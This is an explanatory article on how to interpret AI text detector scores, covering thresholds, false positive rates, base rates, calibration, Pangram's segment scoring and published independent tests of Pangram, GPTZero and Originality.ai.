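# How to read an AI detector's percentage: scores, error rates and base rates

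## AI detectors and the errors they make

An AI text detector is a program that estimates whether a piece of writing was produced by a person or by a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A user might paste in an essay and see "98% AI". Universities use detectors to check student work, and scientific associations use them to check research papers. According to The Atlantic's *America Has a Pangram Problem*, a major publisher pulled a horror novel days before its US release in March 2026, partly because a detector called Pangram had identified the text as AI-generated.

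The percentage an AI detector shows is called the detector score. Detectors differ in what this score measures. Most also turn the score into a verdict, and a verdict of "AI-generated" is called a flag.

A text detector works only from the finished text, without drafts, keystroke records or a chance to question the writer. In *Who Wrote This?*, an essay on the mathematics of detection, Schnell (2026) calls this an inverse problem, meaning that the detector has to infer how the text was produced from the text itself. If a student and a chatbot happened to produce the same paragraph, any detector would have to give both copies the same score.

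### From word prediction to trained classifiers

Early detectors measured how predictable a text was. A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. After "I'm going to take my dog for a", it gives "walk" a high probability and "harbinger" almost none. Perplexity summarizes these probabilities over a whole text. If the model gave the words that actually occur a typical probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20. More predictable text has a lower perplexity. Language models tend to produce probable words, so the early detectors treated low perplexity as a sign of AI. Some also measured "burstiness", which is how much sentences vary in length and structure, on the theory that people vary them more.

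Detectors that treat low perplexity (predictable wording) as a sign of AI can flag human writing, because people write predictable prose too. Legal and technical writing follows set formulas, and someone writing in a second language may use a narrower vocabulary. These detectors are also easy to evade, since swapping common words for rarer synonyms raises the perplexity of a machine's text.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. Pangram is a neural network, a program that adjusts its internal settings during training until its outputs match the labels. Aerts (2026) explains in *How does Pangram work?*, on the company's own site, that to train it, the company generates an AI text of the same length, tone and topic for each human text in its collection. Because the texts in each pair share a topic and length, the network learns mostly from differences in how they are written.

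Most such pairs are too easy. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) found that beyond a certain point, more randomly chosen examples stopped improving the network. They therefore ran a partly trained version on about 28 million human documents, collected the ones it wrongly flagged as AI, had language models write doubles of those, and trained on the resulting harder pairs. All the human documents dated from 2021 or earlier, to keep AI writing out of the human side.

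This method ties a detector to the models whose output it has learned from. Aerts argues that Pangram can also recognise new models because they inherit much of their predecessors' style, but this does not always hold. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) describes a test with 100 human research abstracts from 2010 and AI versions of each. In March 2026, shortly after GPT-5.4 came out, Pangram 3.2 labelled 66% of that model's abstracts fully human, although it made no mistakes on the human ones. Its accuracy on GPT-5.4 rose sharply after an update in May. The sample is small and covers one genre, but the test shows why a detector's version number matters.

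A newer approach uses general-purpose models with no special training in detection. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave such models a single text and a standard prompt, without web access or tools, and asked what share of the prose AI had produced. They counted an answer of half or more as AI. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy on prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. These models also give reasons and quote the passages they rely on. Asking a chatbot whether AI wrote a text has gone from poor practice in 2023 to a serious method with the best models of late 2026.

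### Two errors and a threshold

All these detectors can flag a human-written text as AI, which is a false positive, or fail to flag an AI-generated text, which is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that a detector flags, and sensitivity is the share of AI-generated texts that it flags. A detector with 95% sensitivity therefore misses 5% of AI-generated texts, but readers can't work out its false positive rate from its sensitivity alone.

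A detector flags a text when its score reaches a set threshold. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, write the score as *s* and the threshold as τ. The false positive rate is then the probability that *s* ≥ τ when a person wrote the text, and the miss rate is the probability that *s* < τ when AI wrote it. When τ rises, the false positive rate falls or stays the same, and the miss rate rises or stays the same.

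The table shows the trade-off for an invented detector that scores 1,000 human texts and 1,000 AI texts.

| Threshold for a flag | Human texts flagged | AI texts flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 980 | 20 |
| 80% | 10 | 950 | 50 |
| 95% | 1 | 850 | 150 |

At the middle threshold, the false positive rate is 1% and sensitivity is 95%. At the strictest threshold, the detector wrongly flags nine fewer human writers but misses 100 more AI texts. The detector and its scores are the same in every row. A company could advertise the 98% sensitivity in the top row or the 0.1% false positive rate in the bottom row, but no threshold in the table gives both. For this reason, Emi and Spero set each detector to a false positive rate of 1%, where the products allowed it, before comparing how much AI text each one caught.

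Jabarian and Imas measured the same trade-off in real products, using 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and matching passages from four language models. The human passages served as control texts, which researchers know to be human, usually because they predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. When the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, Pangram's false positives fell from one in 1,000 to none, while the share of Claude Opus 4 passages it missed rose from 1.2% to 2.9%. GPTZero, another commercial detector, had a false positive rate of 0.7% at every threshold. Its scores apparently cluster near the two ends of the scale, so moving the threshold between them changes almost nothing.

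The right threshold depends on which error does more harm. A teacher who may accuse a student has reason to set it high. A shopping site that wants to hold back machine-written reviews for a second look can set it lower.

Users can also shift the threshold without noticing by how they read the labels. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the technical description of a version that Pangram has since replaced, lists four bands on a scale from 0 to 1: human up to 0.25, lightly AI-assisted up to 0.5, moderately AI-assisted up to 0.75, and AI above that. AI-assisted text is text that a person drafted and AI then edited or partly rewrote. A reader who counts everything outside the "human" band as AI has in effect lowered the threshold from 0.75 to 0.25. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) shows this effect in university application essays submitted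 before ChatGPT existed. Pangram and GPTZero seldom labelled these essays "AI", but Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when the researchers also counted "mixed" as AI.

Sensitivity and the false positive rate both describe how often a detector flags texts of known origin. A reader with one flagged essay needs to infer its origin from the flag. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged texts that are AI-generated. In the middle row of the table it is 950 out of 960, or 99%, but half of the 2,000 texts in that row were AI-generated. The share of AI-generated texts in a population is called the base rate. When the base rate is lower, a smaller share of the same detector's flags are correct, and Bayes' theorem can be used to calculate that share. The likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, does not depend on the base rate. It measures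 how many times more likely the detector is to flag an AI text than a human one. The ratio is 95 in the middle row and 850 in the bottom row.

### Why some error remains, and why length helps

Could a good enough detector avoid both errors? Schnell's argument that it could not, as long as people and machines can produce some of the same texts, starts from an imaginary list of every possible essay. Human writers produce each essay *x* with some probability P_H(*x*), and AI produces it with some probability P_A(*x*). Suppose that half of all essays come from each source and that an ideal detector knows both probabilities exactly. Its best policy is to name the likelier source every time. It will still be wrong whenever the less likely source was the true one, and for each essay that adds half of the smaller probability to its average error. Adding up over all essays gives

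smallest possible average error = ½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if they have no text in common. The overlap is 1 − TV. If it is 2%, the ideal detector errs on 1% of texts, or 20 of the 2,000 in the table. An error of zero would require that no text a person might write could ever come from a machine, which is hard to believe of a two-line thank-you note.

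Schnell has a personal interest in the subject. Pangram rated one of his own newspaper columns 100% AI, according to Semafor's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026), and he said he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. But the formula is a standard result of statistical decision theory, so it does not depend on him. It shows that there is a minimum error but not how large that minimum is. The argument is consistent with an overlap of one in ten thousand or one half, and only tests on real texts can distinguish between them.

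In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) compared four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, and found evidence that the output of more advanced models lay closer to human web text. This gave reason to expect the overlap to grow, and they concluded that reliable detection would become increasingly difficult. So far, this has not happened with commercial chatbots. Aerts attributes this to companies training their assistants to give clear and helpful answers, which leaves habits of style that are hard to suppress.

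Longer texts are easier to classify because small differences between human and AI writing add up. If someone tosses either a fair coin or one that lands heads 55% of the time, the best guess about which coin it was is wrong 47.5% of the time after one toss, but only about 6% of the time after 1,000. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) applied this reasoning to writing. Given a whole paragraph, even a simple detector ranked an AI sample above a human one more than 85% of the time, far better than single words allowed. A later survey, *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024), reports that in theory detection is always possible with enough text unless the two sources are identical, and that around 500 words should suffice even when they differ very little.

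Words in an essay are not independent of one another, though. Schnell notes that extra text can never make the best possible detector worse, but that its error approaches zero only under further assumptions about how human and machine writing differ. In practice, detectors do better on longer texts. GPTZero missed 5% of all the Amazon reviews that Claude Opus 4 wrote for Jabarian and Imas, but 12% of those under 50 words. Pangram refuses texts below a minimum word count for the same reason.

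### The failures of 2023

Much of the public distrust of detectors dates from 2023, when ZeroGPT, a free online detector, labelled part of the US Constitution AI-generated. Ars Technica's *Why AI detectors think the US Constitution was written by AI* (2023) reported that GPTZero had labelled the text "likely to be written entirely by AI", while OpenAI's tool rated it unclear. Simon Willison, an AI researcher, told Ars Technica that he thought detectors were "mostly snake oil". The Constitution was flagged because it appears so often in language models' training data that they can predict nearly every next word. This gives the text low perplexity, which some detectors treat as a sign of machine writing. Emi and Spero describe the same problem with the Declaration of Independence.

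OpenAI released a tool for detecting AI-written text on January 31, 2023. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that on a "challenge set" of English texts, the tool caught 26% of AI writing and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, even though the company had set the threshold high to limit false positives. OpenAI warned that the tool was very unreliable below 1,000 characters, and that it could be extremely confident and wrong on texts unlike its training data. The second warning concerns calibration. If a detector is well calibrated, about 90% of the texts it scores at 90% are AI-generated. OpenAI withdrew the tool on July 20, 2023, because of its "low rate of accuracy". According to Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector*, a widely cited study that year found 14 detection tools "neither accurate nor reliable".

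The best detectors have since become far more accurate. In tests by Desai and colleagues, one of whom works at Pangram, Pangram 4.1 caught about 97% of fully AI-generated texts with almost no false positives. The Constitution case is still a sound objection to any tool that relies on perplexity, and OpenAI's figures are a fair record of one early classifier, but neither is enough to determine whether a flag from a late-2026 detector is right.

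## What the percentage measures

Two detectors can both show "80% AI" for the same ten-page essay and measure different things. One may report the share of the text that reads like machine writing, which here is about eight of the ten pages. The other may report the probability that the essay as a whole is AI-generated, which here is four chances in five. A teacher who confuses the two could mistake a confident finding that the essay is mixed for an uncertain finding that all of it is AI-generated.

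Schnell writes that the number could also be the probability that the writer used AI at some point, a percentile within a reference collection, a measure of similarity, or a model's raw output rescaled to look like a probability. He expects most readers to take it as the probability that AI wrote the text. On that reading, a score of exactly 100% would mean that no person could ever have written the text, which is a very strong claim to make about ordinary prose. If the number is instead the share of passages labeled as AI, 100% means only that every passage received that label.

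### What Pangram, Originality.ai and GPTZero report

Pangram's headline percentage is the share of a document that shows patterns typical of a language model. Pangram explains on its result pages that a 30% score on a ten-page paper means roughly three pages show these patterns. It adds that a low score like this usually points to a hybrid document, such as a human draft edited with an AI tool.

Even when the percentage is a share of the text, the same scan can give different figures depending on how the reader counts AI-assisted passages. The *Pangram 4 review* by eesel, which sells AI writing software, reproduces a Pangram 3.0 result of 80.2% AI-generated, 15.8% AI-assisted and 4% human. A reporter could fairly describe this text as 80% AI, or as 96% if AI-assisted passages count as AI. Desai and colleagues counted AI-assisted text as half because they needed one number per document to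 compare Pangram 4.1 with other detectors. Their rule would give 88% for this text.

Pangram also uses the shares to give a verdict on the whole document. *Pangram 4* (Utomo, 2026) sets out the rules from the model card, the company's description of what version 4 does and where it is likely to fail. The verdict is "Human" if at least 90% of the characters are in passages labelled human, and "AI" if at least 80% are in passages labelled AI-generated. Everything else is "Mixed". A document that is 79% AI-generated and 21% AI-assisted would therefore be "Mixed", although no passage in it is labelled human.

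A fully human result doesn't rule out all use of AI either. According to Desai and colleagues, Pangram measures AI editing by comparing short runs of words before and after, and labels a text AI-assisted only if the amount of editing passes a threshold. One of the datasets they used includes human texts in which AI had changed a median of 2% of the words. Desai and colleagues counted any text that had passed through a language model as AI prose, however light the edit. This conflicts with Pangram's definition, so they did not score Pangram on edited texts.

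Originality.ai, another commercial detector, also describes its score as a share. *Is That Text AI or Not* explains that versions 5.0 and 5.0 Max show the percentage of AI involvement in a text. A table further down the same page instead describes the score as the confidence that a text is AI, original or mixed. The first description is the better guide to a recent score because it names the current versions.

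GPTZero can return a label with no percentage. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI and half human, and got back "human", "mixed" or "AI" for each. To compare the two detectors, the study counted "mixed" as AI. The detectors agreed on 882 articles. In 108 of the 118 disagreements, Pangram's label was AI and GPTZero's was human. Jabarian and Imas worked with numerical scores from GPTZero instead, so anyone who quotes a GPTZero percentage should say which output it came from.

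To find out what a quoted percentage means, a reader needs the product's name and version and, if possible, a link to the result. If the result splits the text into AI, AI-assisted and human parts that add up to 100%, the number is a share of the text. Highlighted passages show which parts the share covers. A screenshot that shows only "80% AI" is not enough to tell what the number means. No calculation can turn a share into the probability that a writer used AI.

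### Inside Pangram 4

Pangram also scores each segment of a text, and these scores are easy to confuse with the headline percentage. Software developers see them when they connect their own programs to the detector. A sample response for version 3.0 in Pangram's *Inference API* describes a document as 70% AI-generated, 20% AI-assisted and 10% human. One segment scores 0.85 with high confidence, and another scores 0.45 with medium confidence. The 0.85 does not mean that the document is 85% AI, because it applies to one segment and is on a different scale from the percentages.

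According to Utomo, version 4 labels a text in several steps. It reads the text in overlapping windows of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), or a few hundred English words. For every token, it estimates the probabilities that the text at that point is human, AI-assisted or AI-generated. It also estimates how much AI was involved in the whole window and whether the window mixes text from different sources. Where windows overlap, the program averages the estimates. A statistical model called a conditional random field then finds the most probable sequence of labels for the whole document, and the program rounds the result to sentence boundaries. The shortest stretch that can have its own label is about two sentences. Because the program chooses the labels together, each sentence's label depends partly on the sentences around it.

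The score for a segment comes from a simple formula:

score = P(AI-generated) + 0.5 × P(AI-assisted)

Utomo gives the example of a segment that scores 0.62. This does not mean that the segment has a 62% chance of being AI-generated, because very different estimates lead to the same score:

| P(AI-generated) | P(AI-assisted) | P(human) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
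| 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.62 |

The top and bottom rows are the extremes, since the three probabilities must add up to 1. In the top row, the segment is either fully AI-generated or fully human, with more than one chance in three that it is human. In the bottom row, it is certainly not purely human, but AI editing is about three times as likely as AI generation. The difference would matter a lot to a writer accused of using a chatbot, but the score alone doesn't show which row applies. The score doesn't determine the displayed label either, because the label comes from the separate calculation over the whole document.

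The same number had other meanings in earlier versions. According to *AI use in American newspapers*, version 2 gave each segment a probability of being AI. For version 3.0, Pangram had three commercial language models edit human texts using 303 different instructions, such as "Make this more descriptive", and trained the detector to estimate how far the editing had moved each text from its original. A score of 0.62 then represented an amount of editing. In Masrour and colleagues' published bands for version 3.3, it meant "moderately AI-assisted". Scores of 0.62 from October 2025, May 2026 and August 2026 are therefore three different measurements, and a chart connecting them would be meaningless.

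Pangram also gives each segment a confidence level of high, medium or low. The model card, as quoted by Utomo, says this level measures how sharply the model's estimates peak and "is not a calibrated probability estimate". Pangram's educational page for the public describes this kind of rating more loosely, as showing how certain a model is about its own percentage. Estimates of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 for a segment have a sharp peak, while estimates of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 are nearly flat. A sharp peak shows that the model scored one answer far above the others, but only tests on texts of known origin can show how often that answer is right.

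### Calibration

If a detector is well calibrated, its 90% scores are right about 90% of the time. More exactly, a score *S* that is supposed to be the probability that a text is AI-generated is calibrated if, for every value *p*,

P(AI-generated, given that *S* = *p*) = *p*.

Few texts receive exactly the same score, so researchers group scores into ranges, often ten, and compare the average score in each range with the share of texts in that range that are AI-generated.

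The table does this for two invented detectors. Each scored 1,000 texts, half of them AI-generated, and 100 texts fell into each range.

| Score range | Average score | AI texts per 100, detector A | AI texts per 100, detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 5% | 4 | 20 |
| 10–20% | 15% | 16 | 27 |
| 20–30% | 25% | 25 | 33 |
| 30–40% | 35% | 34 | 40 |
| 40–50% | 45% | 46 | 46 |
| 50–60% | 55% | 55 | 54 |
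| 60–70% | 65% | 64 | 60 |
| 70–80% | 75% | 76 | 67 |
| 80–90% | 85% | 85 | 73 |
| 90–100% | 95% | 95 | 80 |

Detector A is well calibrated. Its average score differs from the true share of AI-generated texts by 0.6 percentage points on average, and never by more than one. Detector B is overconfident, with an average gap of 8.2 points. When it shows about 95%, one text in five is human, and when it shows about 5%, one in five is AI-generated. A user could correct for this by reading B's 95% as 80%, but only with a table like this one.

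A detector can be well calibrated and still be useless. In a collection where half the texts are AI-generated, a program that gave every text a score of 50% would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help its users distinguish AI texts from human ones. But a detector that scored every AI text at 90% and every human text at 60% would separate them perfectly if its users set the threshold between the two. Its scores would still be badly wrong as probabilities, since none of the texts scored at 60% would be AI-generated. A company can therefore report excellent accuracy for a detector whose percentages mean very little as probabilities.

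A detector's calibration also depends on the collection of texts it is used on. Schnell points out that a detector calibrated on equal numbers of human and AI texts may not be calibrated in a classroom where AI essays are much rarer or much more common, although its scores can be adjusted if the new base rate is known.

Pangram's headline number is the share of a document that is AI text, so the most direct test of its calibration is whether the reported share matches the true one. A document with 30% AI text should get a score near 30%. A second test is to treat the share as if it were a probability and count how many of the documents with a given score are AI-written. Desai and colleagues ran the second test on Pangram 4.1 and found that it is "rarely wrong when it reports AI". In their study, none of the 9,687 English texts that they could trust to be human received an AI verdict.

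This is strong evidence about high scores but weaker evidence about the middle of the scale, because the researchers left out human texts that AI had rewritten or polished. Almost every remaining document was wholly human or wholly AI-generated, so its true AI share was 0% or 100%, and a score of 60% would have misstated that share. AI had also written roughly six in ten of these documents, a far higher proportion than in many places where people use detectors.

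### What splitting a text does to its score

In July 2026, an accuser told the essayist Freddie deBoer that Pangram had flagged part of one of his old posts. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer recounts running the section, about 300 words on the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates, through Pangram himself. Pangram rated it 100% AI with high confidence. He then submitted the whole essay, about 5,000 words, and Pangram rated it 100% human, also with high confidence. When he cut the flagged section into smaller pieces, Pangram rated some of them 100% human.

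A detector that divides texts into segments can produce this pattern without malfunctioning, because it may group the same words differently when they are part of a longer text. For example, a detector might score every 100 words, with positive scores pointing to AI, and flag a segment of up to 300 words if its scores total at least +3. A 300-word section that scores +1 per 100 words is flagged when submitted alone, but any one of its 100-word parts would pass alone. In the full essay, the paragraphs on either side score −2 per 100 words, and a segment boundary falls after the section's first 100 words. Those 100 words join the 200 before them, for a total of −3, and the other 200 join the 100 that follow, for a total of 0, so neither segment is flagged.

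Pangram's calculation is more complicated, but its segments work in a similar way. The company's founder explained in a reply under deBoer's essay that version 3.3 worked on segments of roughly 150 to 350 words. The flagged section was about the size of one segment, and in the full essay the boundaries could have fallen elsewhere. Pan (2025) writes in *Introducing the New Result Page* that before version 2.0, Pangram cut texts into fixed chunks that sometimes overlapped, and that users often asked why it had marked the same passage as both AI and human. Utomo quotes someone who was checking a student's work and saw paragraphs turn from green to red when scanned together with new ones.

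The imaginary detector doesn't explain the confidence ratings, though. Two of its three unflagged totals, +1 and 0, are near the threshold, whereas Pangram reported high confidence both that the section was entirely AI and that the essay containing it was entirely human. Even calibrated probabilities can disagree in this way, because 300 words provide less evidence than 5,000, but at least one of Pangram's two results was wrong. If deBoer wrote the post without AI, as he insists, the result for the section was wrong. He wrote the post after ChatGPT's release, so it can't serve as a control text, and he concedes that readers may discount his word because he has a reason to lie.

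A second experiment avoids this difficulty because the origin of every sentence is known. deBoer added 71 words from ChatGPT to 239 words he had published in 2017, so 23% of the text was AI-written. Pangram reported 100% with high confidence. He writes that dozens of trials with spliced texts produced only results of 100% human or 100% AI, and he concluded that the percentage meter did not work.

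Segment size can account for much of this. If a text fits into one segment and the segment gets one label, the only possible shares are 0% and 100%. With two equal segments, 50% becomes possible, and with ten, the share moves in steps of 10%. In version 3.3, a 310-word passage made one segment, or two at most. This fits the founder's explanation that Pangram labelled a whole segment AI when it showed major signs of AI writing. Pangram had already disclosed the limit in the model card for version 3.1, giving the detector's resolution as about 75 words. But the result page still showed a percentage that looked far more precise than the measurement was, so deBoer's complaint stands for short texts. The percentage is much more informative for a 5,000-word essay, which has 15 to 30 segments.

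Long texts have the opposite weakness. deBoer found that he could place AI-generated text inside a long enough piece of human writing and get a result of 100% human. Pangram 4, released later that month, allows labels to change after about two sentences, which should reduce both problems, though Utomo expects context to still have some effect. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) also questions whether readers can treat the detector's results as evidence of a text's origin regardless of context. It describes exploratory trials with Pangram and reproduces two reports from version 4.1, but it does not present the trials as a systematic evaluation, so they can't show how much context still matters in the newer version.

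deBoer also set out to write something that Pangram would wrongly flag. After about fifteen minutes he had a hundred words arguing that free school lunches lead to communism, which Pangram rated 100% AI with high confidence. He argues that this matters outside experiments, because some people naturally write the way he was writing on purpose, especially in a second language or a formulaic style. The founder compared it to carrying a gun-shaped object through an airport scanner, and argued that deliberate attempts to fool a detector should be kept apart from its error rate among ordinary writers. He is right that one contrived paragraph can't show how often real writers are flagged. But it does show that the detector responds to features of prose that a person can produce, so deBoer's question about people who write that way all the time needs an answer from tests on their writing.

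It is better to scan a whole document at once than piece by piece, as Utomo recommends. An excerpt's score should carry less weight than the score for the whole text. Pangram's founder agrees that a 100% result on a 5,000-word essay means much more than the same result on a single paragraph, and wrote that the company was still working out how to convey this to users.

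## Which error rates apply to the text in question

In tests by its own makers in 2026, reported by Masrour and colleagues, Pangram 3.3 wrongly flagged about one human-written poem in 200 but only about one biomedical paper in 10,000, roughly a fiftyfold difference. A detector's false positive rate depends on the kind of text, so a reader with a flagged text needs the rate for similar writing.

### Measuring a false positive rate

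To measure a false positive rate, researchers run control texts through one version of a detector and count the flags. The results can vary a lot, as tests of GPTZero show. *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* (Emi, 2025) reports that GPTZero claimed a rate of 1%, while Pangram measured GPTZero's rate at 2.01% on its own collection of texts. Emi co-founded Pangram, so he is not a neutral judge of a rival. Jabarian and Imas measured 0.7%, and the research group Epoch AI found no errors in 495 passages. These tests used different versions of GPTZero and different texts. Jabarian and Imas included product reviews averaging 80 words, whereas Epoch AI's passages were all about 500 words long.

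Pangram's own rates in March 2025 ranged from 0.0% for congressional transcripts and movie scripts to 0.23% for recipes, with academic essays at 0.004%. Emi's explanation is that recipes give the detector less evidence because they are short and rarely use complete sentences, and that it was trained on fewer of them because they are less common online than essays or news.

He also describes how the company tests a new version. It uses large sets of 10,000 to 10 million documents from before ChatGPT that it has kept out of training, sets of about 1,000 texts that staff have checked by eye, and small sets of known hard cases. Early on, the hand-checked sets exposed a flaw in one trial version, which did very well on Wikipedia articles in the large set but badly on articles that staff had gathered themselves. The human articles in the large set showed the pronunciation of names in an odd format,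 and the detector had learned to rely on that format instead of the writing. Keeping the large set out of training didn't reveal the problem because its articles shared this quirk with the training texts.

Control texts can also contain machine-written material. Desai and colleagues found machine-translated spam, as well as web snippets dated before 2022 to which someone had later added AI-written summaries, and left both out of their false positive count. When a detector errs only once in thousands of texts, a few mislabelled texts can multiply the measured rate. But removing them can bias the rate downward if researchers closely check only the texts the detector flagged.

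### Pangram 4's published rates

Pangram released version 4 on July 29, 2026. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* reported the company's figure of roughly one error per 24,000 documents. According to eesel's review, that figure comes from Pangram's test on one million English samples from FineWeb, a public collection of web text. The detector wrongly flagged 0.0041% of them, or about 41. It also missed 0.34% of 519,993 texts by 26 language models, ranging from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.6% for Grok 4.3.

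A million texts are enough to measure the false positive rate on FineWeb quite precisely. But FineWeb is mostly ordinary web prose, so that rate is less useful for judging a sonnet or a safety manual. Results for the previous version of Pangram show how far a rate can shift with the collection. eesel lists 14 times as many false positives for that version on the same million texts, or about one in 1,700, whereas Emi gave Pangram's overall rate in 2025 as about one in 10,000. Both can be right, because the 2025 figure was for an earlier version tested on a different mixture of essays, reviews, news and other genres.

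Pangram ran these tests on its own product, but it has also published unflattering results. According to eesel, version 4 did worse than version 3 on every part of DetectRL, a public benchmark.

### Independent tests and the policy cap

Jabarian and Imas, who declare no conflict of interest, tested detectors on 1,992 human passages: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. For each detector and genre, they chose the threshold with the largest gap between sensitivity and the false positive rate. They did this knowing which passages were human, so the resulting error rates are best-case figures for every product. GPTZero wrongly flagged 2.4% of the Amazon reviews but only 0.45% of the novel excerpts, which were about twelve times as long. Pangram's rates were 0.5% and zero. An open-source detector trained on GPT-2's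 output wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of the human passages, depending on the genre.

Under Jabarian and Imas's "policy cap", an institution first decides on the highest false positive rate it will accept, for example 0.5%. It then adjusts each detector's threshold to keep the rate on a relevant sample of human texts within that cap, and compares how much AI text each detector still misses. This makes products with different scoring scales comparable, and it requires the institution to state openly how many false accusations it will tolerate. Jabarian and Imas found that only Pangram could meet a cap of 0.5% without missing much more AI text. Originality.ai came second.

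The cap is reliable only for text similar to the sample used to set the threshold. A university that sets its threshold on novels and then scans lab reports has no assurance that it will stay under the cap. The size of the sample also limits how low a cap can usefully be. With 1,992 passages, a cap of 0.5% permits nine wrong flags, but a cap of 0.01% works out to a fifth of one, so it permits no errors in that sample.

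Epoch AI tested the versions available in June 2026. An AI coding agent selected 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists and copied five passages by each from archived pages from before 2022. Epoch AI then had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write new passages. In the imitation condition, the model read five of an author's passages and wrote a new piece in the same style. In the basic condition, it received only a short request, such as one for a story about a lost dog.

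| | Pangram 3.3.2 | GPTZero | Originality.ai Turbo 3.0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged, of 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| AI passages from a short request missed, of 297 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| AI passages imitating an author missed, of 297 | 30 | 32 | 53 |
| Missed imitations of scientific writing, of 99 | 25 | 24 | 29 |

Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 errors were in fiction, where it flagged about one human passage in ten. Jabarian and Imas had found it wrong on only 0.25% of their novel excerpts. They used older novels, longer excerpts, a different version of the detector and their own thresholds, and any of these could explain the gap. Fiction is evidently too broad a category for a single error rate.

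Sensitivity varies just as much. All three detectors caught nearly everything the models wrote from a short request, but they missed 10% to 18% of the imitations. Pangram did worst on Gemini's imitations of scientists, missing 16 of 33 passages. Epoch AI counted a "mixed" verdict as a miss because AI had written the whole passage. Counting "mixed" as a catch would have lowered Pangram's overall miss rate on imitations from 10% to 6%. A person who knows how to prompt a model therefore has a fair chance of getting past a detector, but imitation doesn't change the false positive rate, which measures how often honest writers get flagged.

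### What zero errors can rule out

Zero errors in 495 passages does not mean an error rate of zero. Suppose a detector wrongly flags a share *p* of all human texts of some kind. The chance that it makes no errors on *n* texts, drawn at random, is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

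If a detector makes no errors on *n* texts, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Test of Pangram | Human texts | Wrong flags | Rules out only rates above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, version 3.3.2 | 495 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Jabarian and Imas, 2025, thresholds of 0.5 and higher | 1,992 | 0 | 0.15% |
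| Desai and colleagues, version 4.1 | 9,687 | 0 | 0.03% |

Epoch AI's result alone therefore can't distinguish a detector that wrongly flags one text in 24,000 from one that wrongly flags one in 200. The much larger sample of Desai and colleagues rules out a rate above about one in 3,200, although one member of that team works at Pangram. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports an outside test in which Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 older web pages, which gives a similar upper limit.

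Using the rule of three, eesel estimates that it would take about 73,000 human texts to confirm an error rate of one in 24,000. But this requires zero errors, and a detector whose true rate is exactly one in 24,000 would make three on average and would make none only about one time in twenty. A more realistic goal would be to show that the rate is below one in 12,000, using 240,000 human texts. A detector as good as Pangram says version 4 is would make ten errors on average in that sample. It would have about a four in five chance of making twelve or fewer, which is few enough to rule out a rate of one in 12,000.

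Testing 240,000 documents would cost about $90,000 at Pangram 4.1's standard price, which Desai and colleagues put at $376 per 1,000 documents of the length they used, about 750 words. This cost helps explain why the only test of that size is the company's own.

The rule of three also assumes that the texts are independent, and Epoch AI warns that its human passages are not, since each author supplied five. This matters for Freddie deBoer's question about people whose natural style resembles a chatbot's. If false positives come from the habits of particular writers, the number of writers matters more than the number of passages. None of the 99 authors had a flagged passage, so up to about 3% (3/99) of such authors could still have a style that would get at least one of five passages flagged.

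Readers can find the test closest to their text and use a range of error rates. For a 700-word English newspaper column that Pangram 4.1 has flagged, the company's rate of one in 24,000 is optimistic, and one in 3,200 is cautious. Neither rate applies to a poem, for which the closest figure is the 0.49% that Masrour and colleagues measured for version 3.3.

### Non-native and African writers

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) is the best-known evidence that early detectors, which looked for predictable wording, were unfair to people writing in a second language. The detectors tested flagged 61% of essays that Chinese students wrote for the TOEFL, an English-language exam. The newsletter post *AI Detection* and many others repeat this figure. It shows a serious flaw in the tools of early 2023, and institutions that used them on international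 students had good reason to stop.

The figure doesn't carry over to the detectors of 2026. In their model card, Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 flagged none of the 91 essays from that study. This is limited evidence, because a detector that wrongly flags 3% of such essays could still flag none in a sample of 91. The essays have also been public for years, and the model card warns that companies can train their detectors on public benchmarks, which then stop being a fair test.

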